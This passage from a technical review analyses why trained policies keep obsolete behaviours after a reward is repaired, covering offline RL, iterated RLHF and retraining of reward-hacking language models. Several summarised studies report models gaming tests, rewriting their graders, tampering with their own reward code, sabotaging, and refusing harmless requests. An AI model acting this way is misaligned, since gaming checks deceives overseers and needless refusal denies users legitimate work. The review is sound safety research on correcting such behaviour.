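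Removing visible examples of a behaviour from the teacher's data may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate number sequences. They filtered out sequences that might refer to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student acquired the trait when it came from the same base model as the teacher, but generally not when the base models differed.

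The experiment tested a preference for owls and did not test whether a learned strategy, such as pursuing an obsolete means, spreads in the same way. But it gives reason not to rely on filtering when the teacher and student share a base model. Correcting the teacher before it generates the data would be safer than removing the old behaviour from the data afterwards.

### Extracting a policy from fixed data

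Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on recorded experience. Some methods finish learning a value function, the critic, before they train a policy to use it. Because the critic stays fixed while the policy learns, these methods allow a clean test of how well the policy's behaviour reflects the critic's values.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared ways to make that transfer, using 15,488 training runs across eight simulated environments, including walking robots, mazes and robot arms. They varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately to see which one limited performance.

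They tested three ways of extracting a policy:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies the recorded actions but gives those with a higher advantage more weight. It maximises the average of exp(α[Q(s,a) − V(s)]) ln π(a|s), where α controls how much the values matter.
- DDPG+BC adjusts the policy's action in the direction that increases Q, while a second term keeps it close to the recorded actions.
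- A sampling method, SfBC, first learns to imitate the data. It then draws several actions from the imitation and takes the one with the highest Q.

A simple calculation shows how AWR can preserve an obsolete means despite a perfect critic. Suppose the old means makes up 99 per cent of the recorded actions, and the new means is better by Δ. If the policy fits the objective exactly, the odds in favour of the old means are

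99 × exp(−αΔ)

With Δ = 1 and α = 3, the policy still chooses the old means 83 per cent of the time. It chooses the new means more often than the old only if α is above 4.6, or above 46 in the key room, where Δ is 0.1. Further training doesn't help, because this policy is already optimal under the objective. The sampling method has a similar problem, since it needs 69 draws for an even chance of including the new means.

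Park and colleagues found a large difference between the methods in practice. DDPG+BC did as well as or better than AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. These are some of the average scores:

| Task (value-learning method) | AWR | SfBC | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Running robot, exploratory data (SARSA) | 78 | 89 | 131 |
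| Maze with varying goals (CRL) | 37 | 51 | 58 |
| Maze with one goal (IQL) | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Robot arm controlled from images (IQL) | 23 | 14 | 20 |

All three scores in a row come from the same value functions, so the highest score is a lower bound on what a policy could achieve using them. For the walking robot, AWR scored only about half the highest score. We can't calculate its full shortfall, because even the best of the three methods may not have produced the best policy possible from those value functions.

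The difference is partly due to AWR's weights, which are always positive, so AWR trains the policy to copy even poor actions. Raising α gives the values more influence on the policy, but a few examples then dominate, since a weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times a weight of e². In the maze with varying goals, this made AWR overfit a small dataset. DDPG+BC can also move to actions somewhat outside the recorded range if their estimated values are higher.

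A good extraction method can still leave the policy wrong in unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues let agents continue learning through interaction on six tasks and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the error on the original data stayed flat while the error in the states the agents visited fell. The policies had already learned about as much as they could from the recorded states, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in other states.

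One remedy lets the value function adjust each action at the moment of choice:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a)

Here β is a step size and ∇ₐQ is the direction in which changing the action increases Q most. Another remedy keeps training the policy on the states it encounters, with the value function still fixed. Both remedies improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested. The first remedy is particularly relevant to an obsolete means, because a corrected Q would affect the next action without any policy update. But it makes only a small local adjustment, so it may not move the agent between options that are far apart.

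These results concern continuous actions such as joint movements. Park and colleagues caution that their advice may not carry over to a choice between separate actions, where an agent can pick the action with the highest Q without a stored policy. They did not change the reward after collecting the data. To test an obsolete means directly, an experimenter could relabel the recorded rewards, retrain the value function, and compare the policies that each method extracts from it.

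Value learning can still be the main obstacle. In the single-goal maze, where rewards are rare and the route is long, the value-learning method mattered more than the extraction method. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), a later paper by much of the same group, found that standard offline methods performed poorly on complex tasks even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. It attributes this mainly to long horizons, which let errors build up as value estimates pass back through many steps and also make the policy harder to learn. Methods that shortened the horizon did much better. On long tasks, improving the extraction method may therefore only make the policy follow a wrong value function more closely.

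## Iterated RLHF: a new reward model and an old policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict those judgements. If the reward model's scores are wrong, developers can retrain it, but the language model keeps answering as before until they train it further too.

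Suppose the first reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the language model learned to pad 99 per cent of its answers. The developers then retrain the reward model, and concise answers now score higher, so padding has become an obsolete means of getting a high score.

### From preferences to answers

RLHF usually starts from a supervised model, a language model that developers have already trained to imitate example answers. It writes two answers to each prompt, and people pick the better one. The reward model R then learns to predict their choices, usually on the assumption that the chance of preferring answer a₁ to answer a₀ is

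1 / (1 + exp(−[R(a₁) − R(a₀)]))

A score difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time. In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy, and an algorithm such as PPO trains it to write answers with high scores.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the remaining return from a partly written answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, while a KL penalty applies at every token. This penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

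An updated reward model therefore affects behaviour less directly than an updated critic does. It changes the scores of the policy's new answers, but the critic's values for partly written answers stay out of date, and distort the policy's updates, until the critic has learned from enough new scores.

GRPO removes this step because it has no critic. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole answer as a single action. The reward model's score is then the action's value, so we can measure the correction lag from when the reward model first ranks concise answers highest.

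The old policy can also delay the correction of the reward model. If the policy pads 99 per cent of its answers, both answers are padded in 98 per cent of new pairs, and only about 20 pairs in 1,000 compare a padded answer with a concise one.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Iterated RLHF repeatedly collects preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrains the reward model and then trains the policy again. It is a common remedy for over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how the policy's starting point affects the result.

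The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of human raters. It compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each round and also scored the finished policies. Each of the four rounds included 6,000 PPO steps. Wolf and colleagues ran most configurations with eight random seeds, but ran one version that restarted from the supervised model with only four.

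They compared three ways to start a round:

| Policy at the start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervised model | Most robust, with the highest gold reward |
| The last policy | Over-optimised again in round two, with mean gold reward at or below zero in rounds three and four |
| An interpolation between the last policy and its own starting point | Improved steadily on average but stayed behind restarting |

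In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences. Restarting worked best when the reward model trained on the preference data from all rounds so far, although the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

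The continued policy did badly even though the reward model kept receiving new data. With the same method of sampling old and new preferences, restarted policies improved in every round.

Interpolation averages the network weights of two policies. This does not exactly average their scores, so a calculation that assumes it does is only a guide. Averaging the scores of a policy that pads 99 per cent of its answers and one that pads half would give a policy that pads about 91 per cent. With η = 0.1 and a value gap of 1, the softmax policy gradient would then need about 72 exact updates to reach even odds, instead of 541. But averaging only halves the score gap, so a policy with an extreme preference would still need many updates. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that interpolation did not fix the most strongly over-optimised runs.

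### Why the continued policy may have failed

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the drop in entropy during the prolonged training. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate entropy from other differences between the runs.

The continued policy also started each later round much further from the supervised model. By the end it had trained for 24,000 PPO steps, compared with 6,000 for a restarted policy since its last restart. Reward models tend to be less accurate on answers unlike those in their training data. In the runs that restarted, the scores of the trained reward model and the gold model diverged again at high KL in every round. The continued policy may therefore have followed errors in the new reward model, in which case correction lag was not the only problem.

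The two methods also had different reward models, because each model learned from its own policy's answers. Round two is the fairest comparison because both methods had the same kind of first-round policy and so collected similar preference data. The continued policy still over-optimised in that round, as it had before.

The KL penalty is an unlikely cause. Its weight was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by 0.02 points. If the reference padded 99 per cent of its answers, any value gap above about 0.0005 would outweigh the penalty.

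The models were small, which limits how far the result applies. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that policy size did not change the shape of the over-optimisation curve, but that evidence came from a single round of RLHF and did not test recovery. In their own experiment, interpolation worked considerably better with the larger reward model.

A more direct test would continue training an over-optimised policy on the gold model's scores. If the policy recovered quickly, the retrained reward models would be the more likely cause of the failure. If it remained stuck while a restarted policy improved on the same scores, the continued policy would be the cause.

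### How a KL penalty can preserve an old preference

With a stronger penalty, an old preference can survive even unlimited training on a correct reward. For one prompt, the policy maximises

Σ π(a)R(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The quantity R(a) − β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(a), as in the proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), gives

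π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(R(a)/β)

In a task with several steps, Q(s,a), with the later penalties included, takes the place of R(a).

If the new means is better by Δ, the odds in favour of the old means are the reference's odds times exp(−Δ/β). Advantage-weighted regression gave the same formula, with α in place of 1/β. For a reference that uses the old means 99 per cent of the time, the new means wins only if

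β < Δ / ln 99

For Δ = 1, that limit is about 0.22.

The penalty also changes the speed of the correction. Let x be the policy's score gap in favour of the old means and x_ref the reference's. Each exact softmax update reduces x by

2ηp(1−p)[Δ − β(x_ref − x)]

where p is the probability of the old means. As the policy moves away from the reference, the penalty cancels more of the advantage. At β = 0.5 it cancels all of it once the gap has fallen from 4.6 to 2.6, and the policy stops there. If the policy starts at the reference, with η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the results are:

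| β | Final share of the old means | Updates until the policy prefers the new means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 0% | about 541 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | about 620 |
| 0.2 | 40% | about 820 |
| 0.5 | 93% | never |
| 1 | 97% | never |

In the last two rows the correction lag never ends, although the reward is correct and training continues.

If the old and new answers earn the same reward, no value of β removes the reference policy's preference between them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training then leaves the answers' relative probabilities as they were in the reference policy. An unnecessary step that doesn't lower the reward could therefore persist indefinitely.

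Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference policy. If the reference favors one of two equally good answers 99 to 1 and β = 0.5, the other needs a bonus of 0.5 × ln 99, or about 2.3, to become equally likely. The method improved diversity without reducing quality in language models and a molecule-design model. To correct an obsolete means this way, someone would first have to find the neglected answer.

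### When the reference has the old preference

Whether a KL penalty slows the correction depends on the reference policy. Suppose the policy pads 99 per cent of its answers, but the reference is a supervised model that pads only half. The penalty then pulls the policy away from padding. With β = 0.5, η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the policy gets down to padding half its answers after about 207 updates, compared with 541 without a penalty. It eventually pads 12 per cent.

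If the reference is the over-optimised policy, the penalty instead discourages the new policy from dropping the padding. Developers who continue from the last policy and also make it the new reference therefore keep the old preference in both the policy's starting point and the objective. Lowering β weakens it only in the objective. Restarting from the supervised model and using that model as the reference removes the preference from both, unless the supervised model already had it.

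*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the penalty protects a policy when faulty rewards push it towards bad answers. Any β above zero prevents bad answers from taking over completely, although their share can still come very close to 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, a bad reference prevents a good correction from being complete, though at β = 0.1 in the table the remainder is only 0.4 per cent.

A reference can also block a new means by almost never using it. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies this with distilled models, which tend to lose rare behaviours. Such a model seldom produces the lost behaviour, so training has few chances to reward it, and the KL penalty discourages it when it does appear. If the old means is a million times more likely than the new one under the reference, and the new one's value is higher by 1, the optimal policy is more likely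 to use the new means only when β is below about 0.07.

Cha and Cho compared preference training before distillation with preference training after it. Training after distillation gave worse results, both with simple artificial distributions and with small language models from the SmolLM2 family, which earned substantially lower rewards and produced less of the desired behaviour. Because the distilled model served as both the starting policy and the reference, the comparison does not show how much of the harm came from the penalty.

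### Moving the reference during training

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on new answers mixed with 10 per cent old data, makes the current policy the reference, and continues training. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis showing that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a GRPO-trained policy succeeds more often than its reference. This helps explain why updating the reference in stages works.

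*Scaling Up RL* gives a different reason for these resets. Over a long run, the KL term can dominate the objective, so the policy changes less and less. The training method therefore resets the reference to a recent policy and restarts the optimiser, which clears the momentum from earlier updates. Neither step changes the policy's current preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues show that if every stage reaches its optimum, k stages with penalty β end at the same policy as one stage with penalty β/k. Extending their formula to a reward that changes between stages gives

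log odds after k stages = log odds at the start + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)/β

where each Δ is the advantage of the old means over the new one in that stage, negative once the new means is better. The moving reference therefore adds up past rewards in the same way as Hedge.

Resetting the reference can complete a correction that a fixed reference would stop. If the old means start with a 99 per cent share, β is 0.5 and the gap is 1 in favour of the new means, the old means' share falls to 93 per cent after the first stage, 64 per cent after the second and 20 per cent after the third. But resets made while the old means still worked also strengthen the policy's preference for them. Three stages with a gap of 1 in favour of the old means would raise their share from 50 per cent to 99.75 per cent, and it would then take three stages with the gap reversed to bring the share back to 50 per cent. With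 a reference fixed at even odds, the share would never have passed 88 per cent.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives theoretical support for repeated resets. It analyses a version of PPO without clipping and proves that, under its assumptions, the policy comes close to the best available one with high probability. A strong penalty within each stage stabilises the updates by keeping the policy near both its reference and that stage's target. The result is for a fixed reward, so it does not show how long a policy takes to recover from an earlier reward.

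Experiments with a fixed reward model also favour resets in some settings. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the judge. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference reset during training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
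| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Lowering β instead did not match these gains, although the formula predicts the same final policy. After 1,200 steps, the trained reward model scored the two approaches similarly, but the judge scored resets much higher. Ackermann and colleagues think training longer within each stage leads the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference with one model size and worse with two others.

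These experiments show that resets can reduce over-optimisation of one reward model, but not that they help a policy recover after developers replace that model. Wolf and colleagues did change the reward model, but their penalty was so weak that moving the reference could hardly have made a difference.

### Re-optimising for a repaired reward

Another approach is to solve a new optimisation problem each time the reward is repaired. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, their algorithm computes the best policy for the current reward, collects preferences and updates the correction.

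In the algorithm's idealised form, the new policy depends only on the repaired reward, so it keeps no old preferences. This holds only if training reaches the optimum, and a policy that continued from the previous round might stop short of it. Restarting the policy each round avoids that particular risk.

The method also addresses the shortage of useful comparisons. It normally has people compare the current policy's behaviour with that of a separate reference policy, which is used as a source of contrasting examples, not as a KL anchor. In the padding example, if the reference policy padded half its answers, about 500 of 1,000 pairs would contain one padded and one concise answer, instead of 20.

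When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. On tasks designed to expose faulty rewards, it needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. These were sequential control tasks rather than language tasks, so the results do not show how well the method would remove a language model's old preference.

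Restarting discards useful learning along with the obsolete means. Wolf and colleagues caution that returning to the supervised model each time limits what further optimisation can achieve. They suggest interpolation might eventually catch up, especially with larger reward models, and recommend stopping each round early if developers intend to build on the resulting policy.

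## Language models retrained after learning to exploit a reward

Developers often train language models on a reward computed by a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. If the tests have a gap, the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, a failure known as reward hacking. Closing the gap, like retraining a reward model, changes the language model's behaviour only through further training.

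An exploit is only partly like an obsolete means, because it earned the faulty reward without ever serving the designers' end, whereas fetching the key was once the right thing to do. This difference doesn't affect how fast an exploit fades, since the policy update depends only on reward. It does make the repair harder, because the designers have to find out which parts of the reward were wrong, and any part they miss will keep rewarding the exploit.

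### Early results

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, from flattery to more serious misconduct. A small proportion of the time, the models then altered the code that computed their own reward, although no earlier task had trained them to do so. Retraining a model not to exploit the early tasks reduced this tampering but did not eliminate it.

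*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learned to exploit coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The models then misbehaved in unrelated ways, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools over many steps.

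Three mitigations worked: preventing the exploit, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, which kept the exploit from leading to wider misbehaviour. Of the three, only more varied safety training corrects a model that already misbehaves.

### Delay and incomplete coverage

Both studies suggest that a correction changes the policy in the situations it is trained on and may leave it unchanged elsewhere. More of the same training will remove an old behaviour that survives only because of delay, since it is already fading, but won't help when coverage is incomplete and the behaviour persists in situations that no update reaches.

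In a table of separate scores, coverage is all or nothing. A language model shares its parameters across situations, so training on chat also changes its behaviour in agentic tasks to some degree. Suppose that each time training lowers the exploit's score gap in chat by 1, the gap in agentic tasks falls by κ. If the model starts out using the exploit 99 per cent of the time in both, and only chat is in the training data, exact softmax updates with η = 0.1 and a value gap of 1 give these results:

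| Transfer κ | Exploit rate in agentic tasks when chat reaches 1% | Updates until agentic tasks reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 541 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1,082 |
| 0.25 | 91% | about 4.9 million |
| 0 | 99% | never |

The jump in the third row occurs because chat training has little left to correct once the exploit has almost disappeared from chat. The updates shrink, and so do the already small changes that carry over to agentic tasks. Partial transfer can therefore leave a behaviour almost as persistent as no transfer would. Adding agentic tasks to the training data would remove this obstacle, which fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training helped.

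How far training transfers may depend on the instructions that accompany it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including exploiting visible tests. Each model was trained with one fixed system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message). The more the model's internal response to that prompt differed from its response to the default prompt, the more the new behaviour depended on the training prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

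If corrections spread in the same way, developers should train them under a prompt close to the default. But Zhao and colleagues measured how new behaviours spread and did not test how far the removal of an old behaviour spreads.

### A reward repaired in the middle of training

The clearest measurement of delay is in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, rewarding it for the share of tests it passed. The test program had three known weaknesses. A complete set of tests, initially kept out of training, measured whether the model's solutions worked. A solution counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

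After about 180 training steps, 40 per cent of solutions were exploits. The researchers then copied the model and continued training the copy on the complete tests, without telling it about the change. The exploit rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent. Meanwhile, the share of solutions that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49 per cent.

GRPO has no critic, so the correction lag starts when the reward changes. Beigi and colleagues don't report when honest solutions first outnumbered exploits, but this probably happened within those 20 steps. One reason for the short lag may be that the exploit was far from dominant. By the two-action calculation, a policy that used the exploit 99 per cent of the time and changed at the same pace would need roughly 60 to 110 steps to reach 50 per cent. The lower figure includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which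 enlarges the updates when one behaviour dominates.

Exploit rates were also low, at 4 to 7 per cent, when the rewards were random, even though random rewards do not on average push the policy in any direction. Training on them may have damaged the model's ability to write code that passes any tests. The recovery of honest solutions is therefore better evidence of a real correction than the fall in exploits alone.

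After 80 steps on the complete tests, Beigi and colleagues brought the faulty reward back. The exploit rate rose from 3 to 25 per cent in 22 steps, whereas reaching that level in the original training had taken 164. They take this as a sign that the model had kept the underlying capability. They had also measured that capability separately, by showing the model solutions that passed only the faulty tests and checking whether it recognised that a solution was wrong, predicted that the tests would accept it, and could explain why. The share of cases in which it did all three had stayed at about 73 per cent while the exploit rate fell sharply.

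The exploit's fast return is weaker evidence than this direct measurement, because a softmax policy relearns an action faster from 3 per cent than from a much lower starting point. If the exploit's rate was between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent when training began, the two-action calculation gives about 164 steps for the first rise and 22 for the second, without any hidden capability. With or without a hidden capability, the correction changed how often the model used the exploit but didn't make it hard to relearn.

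### Partial repairs

If a repaired reward still favours some exploits, the policy can learn to use them more often, which is a different problem from delay or incomplete coverage. In three further versions of the experiment, Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three weaknesses and left one open. After 60 steps, the exploit that still worked made up 49, 54 or 61 per cent of all solutions, depending on which weakness remained, compared with 40 per cent for all exploits combined before the repair. The policy had adapted quickly to the new reward, which still favoured that exploit.

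*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found the same over a longer period. It simulated a society that patches its rules whenever someone exploits a loophole, using five environments run for 100 rounds. New loopholes accumulated throughout. In the drug patent and credit card environments, later outputs fitted the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying exploit. Many patches had targeted the visible form of the exploit rather than what made it work.

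*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that policies penalised only for the exploits a detector could find converged to a high rate of exploits that it missed. A fall in detected exploits is therefore not enough to show that a repair has worked.

A penalty for cheating can also be too small. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, fine-tuned a model on about 15,600 solutions to arithmetic puzzles, 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, the model cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases. A penalty kept the rate below 20 per cent, and larger penalties worked better.

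However, even with the largest penalty, cheating earned a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. Cheating was still the best option on any puzzle the model couldn't solve, so some of the remaining cheating was not caused by the policy lagging behind the reward. The penalty also applied from the start of reinforcement learning, before cheating had become common, so it mainly prevented a habit of cheating rather than correcting one.

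In the same experiment, Khalifa and colleagues also tested the model, which had trained only on the arithmetic puzzles, on two sets of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the penalty lowered the rate of cheating from 38 to 15 per cent on one set and from 14 to 3 per cent on the other. The penalty's effect transferred only partially to the first set, where the original model had cheated just 3 per cent of the time.

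### Training an exploiting model on a cleaned reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) corrected models that had already finished RLHF. Their method doesn't need the original reward model. It collects responses to the same prompts from the exploiting model and an earlier version, then trains a new network to tell the two sets of answers apart. The network's scores approximate the reward that must have produced the change.

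A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks internal signals down into many separate features. The method uses one to split each score into contributions from individual features. It then marks the features that contribute unusually much to the scores of known exploits, a step that needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples. Removing these features' contributions gives a cleaned reward. A second version also subtracts a penalty for them.

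A third version uses no reinforcement learning. The exploiting model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the method picks the one with the best corrected score, and the model trains to copy it. The results come from two tests, one with a known true reward and one with a model that had become too cautious:

| Model | Faulty reward minus true reward | True reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
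| Exploiting model | 1.86 | 3.52 | 23.4% |
| After training on the cleaned reward | 0.62 | 4.21 | 10.8% |
| After penalising the exploit features | 0.41 | 4.38 | 8.2% |
| After copying its own best answers | 0.71 | 4.12 | 11.5% |

All three versions corrected much of the behaviour, and the model still refused harmful requests about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers report only the final results, not how the behaviour changed over updates, so the decay time is unknown.

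It is also unclear whether the remaining unnecessary refusals would have faded with more training. The two reinforcement learning versions use a KL penalty whose reference policy is the exploiting model. As in the padding example, this penalty can preserve part of an old preference indefinitely, even with a correct reward. Copying avoids the penalty but works only if the model still sometimes gives good answers.

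### Penalties written during training

Developers can also correct the reward repeatedly as exploits appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Dynalize. Every five training steps, a separate language model checks 32 recent answers and their reward-model scores for bad patterns that the reward model seems to encourage, and it can add one penalty. A judge model then checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each one that applies lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

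Baldo and colleagues tested this on counselling conversations and short stories, training for 200 steps in each case. On both tasks, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score while quality on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. With Dynalize the reward-model score was lower, but quality held up much better:

| Benchmark | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, steps 150–200 | Dynalize, steps 150–200 |
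|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Language models graded both benchmarks, and the main grader was the model that wrote the penalties. Two other graders also gave Dynalize a higher final score on the counselling task, by similar or larger margins.

Each new penalty makes a small correction to a habit that has already formed. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, the share grew the same way until a penalty for such openings took effect. Rarer habits disappeared within a few training steps, while the most common ones continued at low rates until the end of training. Baldo and colleagues plot these declines but give no decay times.

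The common habits may have persisted because of delay, or because the fixed penalty was too small. Even after the 0.5-point penalty, the policy still gains from a habit that raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 points.

Removing a penalty once a habit has faded is also risky, because the reward model still rewards the habit. In the creative-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be reintroduced at step 45. The coding exploit similarly returned quickly when the faulty reward was restored.

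To repair the reward model, the researchers retrained it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that targeted the discovered habits. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then got worse, mostly through different habits. Bad behaviour persisted because of new faults in the reward, so even restarting the policy from an earlier model would not have prevented it.

### Exploits that have almost taken over

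The coding model was using its exploits 40 per cent of the time when the reward changed, and the overcautious model was refusing 23 per cent of harmless requests. Without correction, training can push such rates much higher. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests that graded them, and one ended up exploiting this in 99.9 per cent of cases. That model trained on 16 prompts per step, with a group of 16 answers to each. At that exploit rate, only about one group in 63 would contain an answer that didn't use the exploit, which is about one group every four steps.

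GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so even a perfect repair of the reward would at first produce almost no updates. Wu and Tang did not repair the reward of a finished model, so their experiment does not show how long the exploit would last.

Early in training, both models tried to rewrite the tests in a way that failed, and they largely gave this up after about 10 steps because it earned nothing. But the problems were hard, and honest solutions seldom earned a reward either. After about 25 steps, the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. They went back sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back.

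For the same reason, retraining with a repaired reward works only if some of the model's honest answers succeed. If the model cannot solve a problem, the exploit and the honest attempt both earn zero, so the exploit can persist on the hardest problems even when those problems are in the training data and the reward is correct.

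## Revaluation safeguards that reach the policy

A revaluation safeguard works only if the new values can change the agent's behaviour, either through policy updates or when the agent acts. Testing the safeguard therefore requires checking the agent's behaviour as well as its values.

### The freeze-and-devalue test

The devaluation test for rats works better on artificial agents, because an experimenter can copy the agent and stop it learning. The experimenter starts with two identical copies of a trained agent, makes a means obsolete for one of them, for example by unlocking the box, and leaves the other as a control. The experimenter then freezes all learning, runs both copies from the states where episodes normally begin, and counts how often each uses the means. In their evaluations, Wan and colleagues froze the agent's weights, internal models and replay buffer.

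The next step is to refresh the first copy's critic, keep its policy frozen, and run both copies again. If the first copy drops the means, the critic affects its choices directly. If it doesn't, the test continues by resuming policy updates in both copies and pausing them at regular intervals to repeat the runs. The control shows how much behaviour would have changed from further training alone.

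Starting from normal states matters because an agent may have corrected its behaviour only in the states where it practised. Park and colleagues found that a policy's error in the states it visits predicted its performance better than its error in recorded states did.

Wan and colleagues judge agents by their return rather than by how often they reach the right goal, because in a random environment even an optimal policy sometimes reaches the wrong one. But an agent can earn a high return while still using an obsolete means. In the unlocked key room, an agent that always fetches the key still earns 0.9 out of a possible 1, so the experimenter should also count how often it fetches the key.

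At each pause, the experimenter takes three readings: which means the critic ranks first, which one the policy prefers, and which one the agent actually uses. Different combinations point to different faults:

| Critic ranks first | Policy prefers | Agent uses | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | The critic is wrong, or the policy could not yet use the new means well |
| New | Old | Old | Correction lag, or a policy with no link to the critic |
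| New | Old | New | A search or selection step is overriding a policy that still has the habit |
| New | New | Old | The policy fails at a later step, or something outside it overrides it |
| Old | New | New | Something else, such as a teacher, corrected the policy, and this critic may undo the correction |
| New | New | New | The correction has worked in the states tested |

In the second row, further updates distinguish the two explanations. If the policy is only lagging, the probability of the new means rises, but so slowly at first that the change could take thousands of episodes to detect from behaviour. The experimenter should therefore read the probabilities directly from the policy.

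### How often can means go obsolete?

Suppose that the current means goes obsolete every T updates, that a different one becomes best each time, and that the policy has a lag of L updates. The agent then spends about L/T of its time on obsolete means. If L is greater than T, the next change arrives before the policy has adjusted to the last one, and the agent spends all its time on obsolete means. With the lag of 541 updates from the earlier table, the shares are:

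| Updates between changes (T) | Share of time on obsolete means |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 541 or fewer | 100% |

Revaluing more often helps only up to a point. If the routine runs every R updates and changes come at random times, the critic is out of date for an average of R/2 updates after each change, so the share becomes (R/2 + L)/T. With T = 5,000, revaluing every 1,000 updates gives 21 per cent and revaluing every 100 gives 12 per cent. No schedule can bring the share below 11 per cent, because the L/T term comes from the policy.

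These figures treat L as constant, but the lag of a softmax policy gradient grows with practice. Suppose two means alternate as the best option, each for T updates and with the same value gap. Because unlearning takes as long as learning, the lags in two successive periods add up to T if the policy switches at all. If it never switches, it is wrong in every second period. Either way, the agent prefers the wrong means half the time, whatever T is. Limiting the score gap stops the lag from growing, so the agent is wrong less than half the time if changes are far enough apart.

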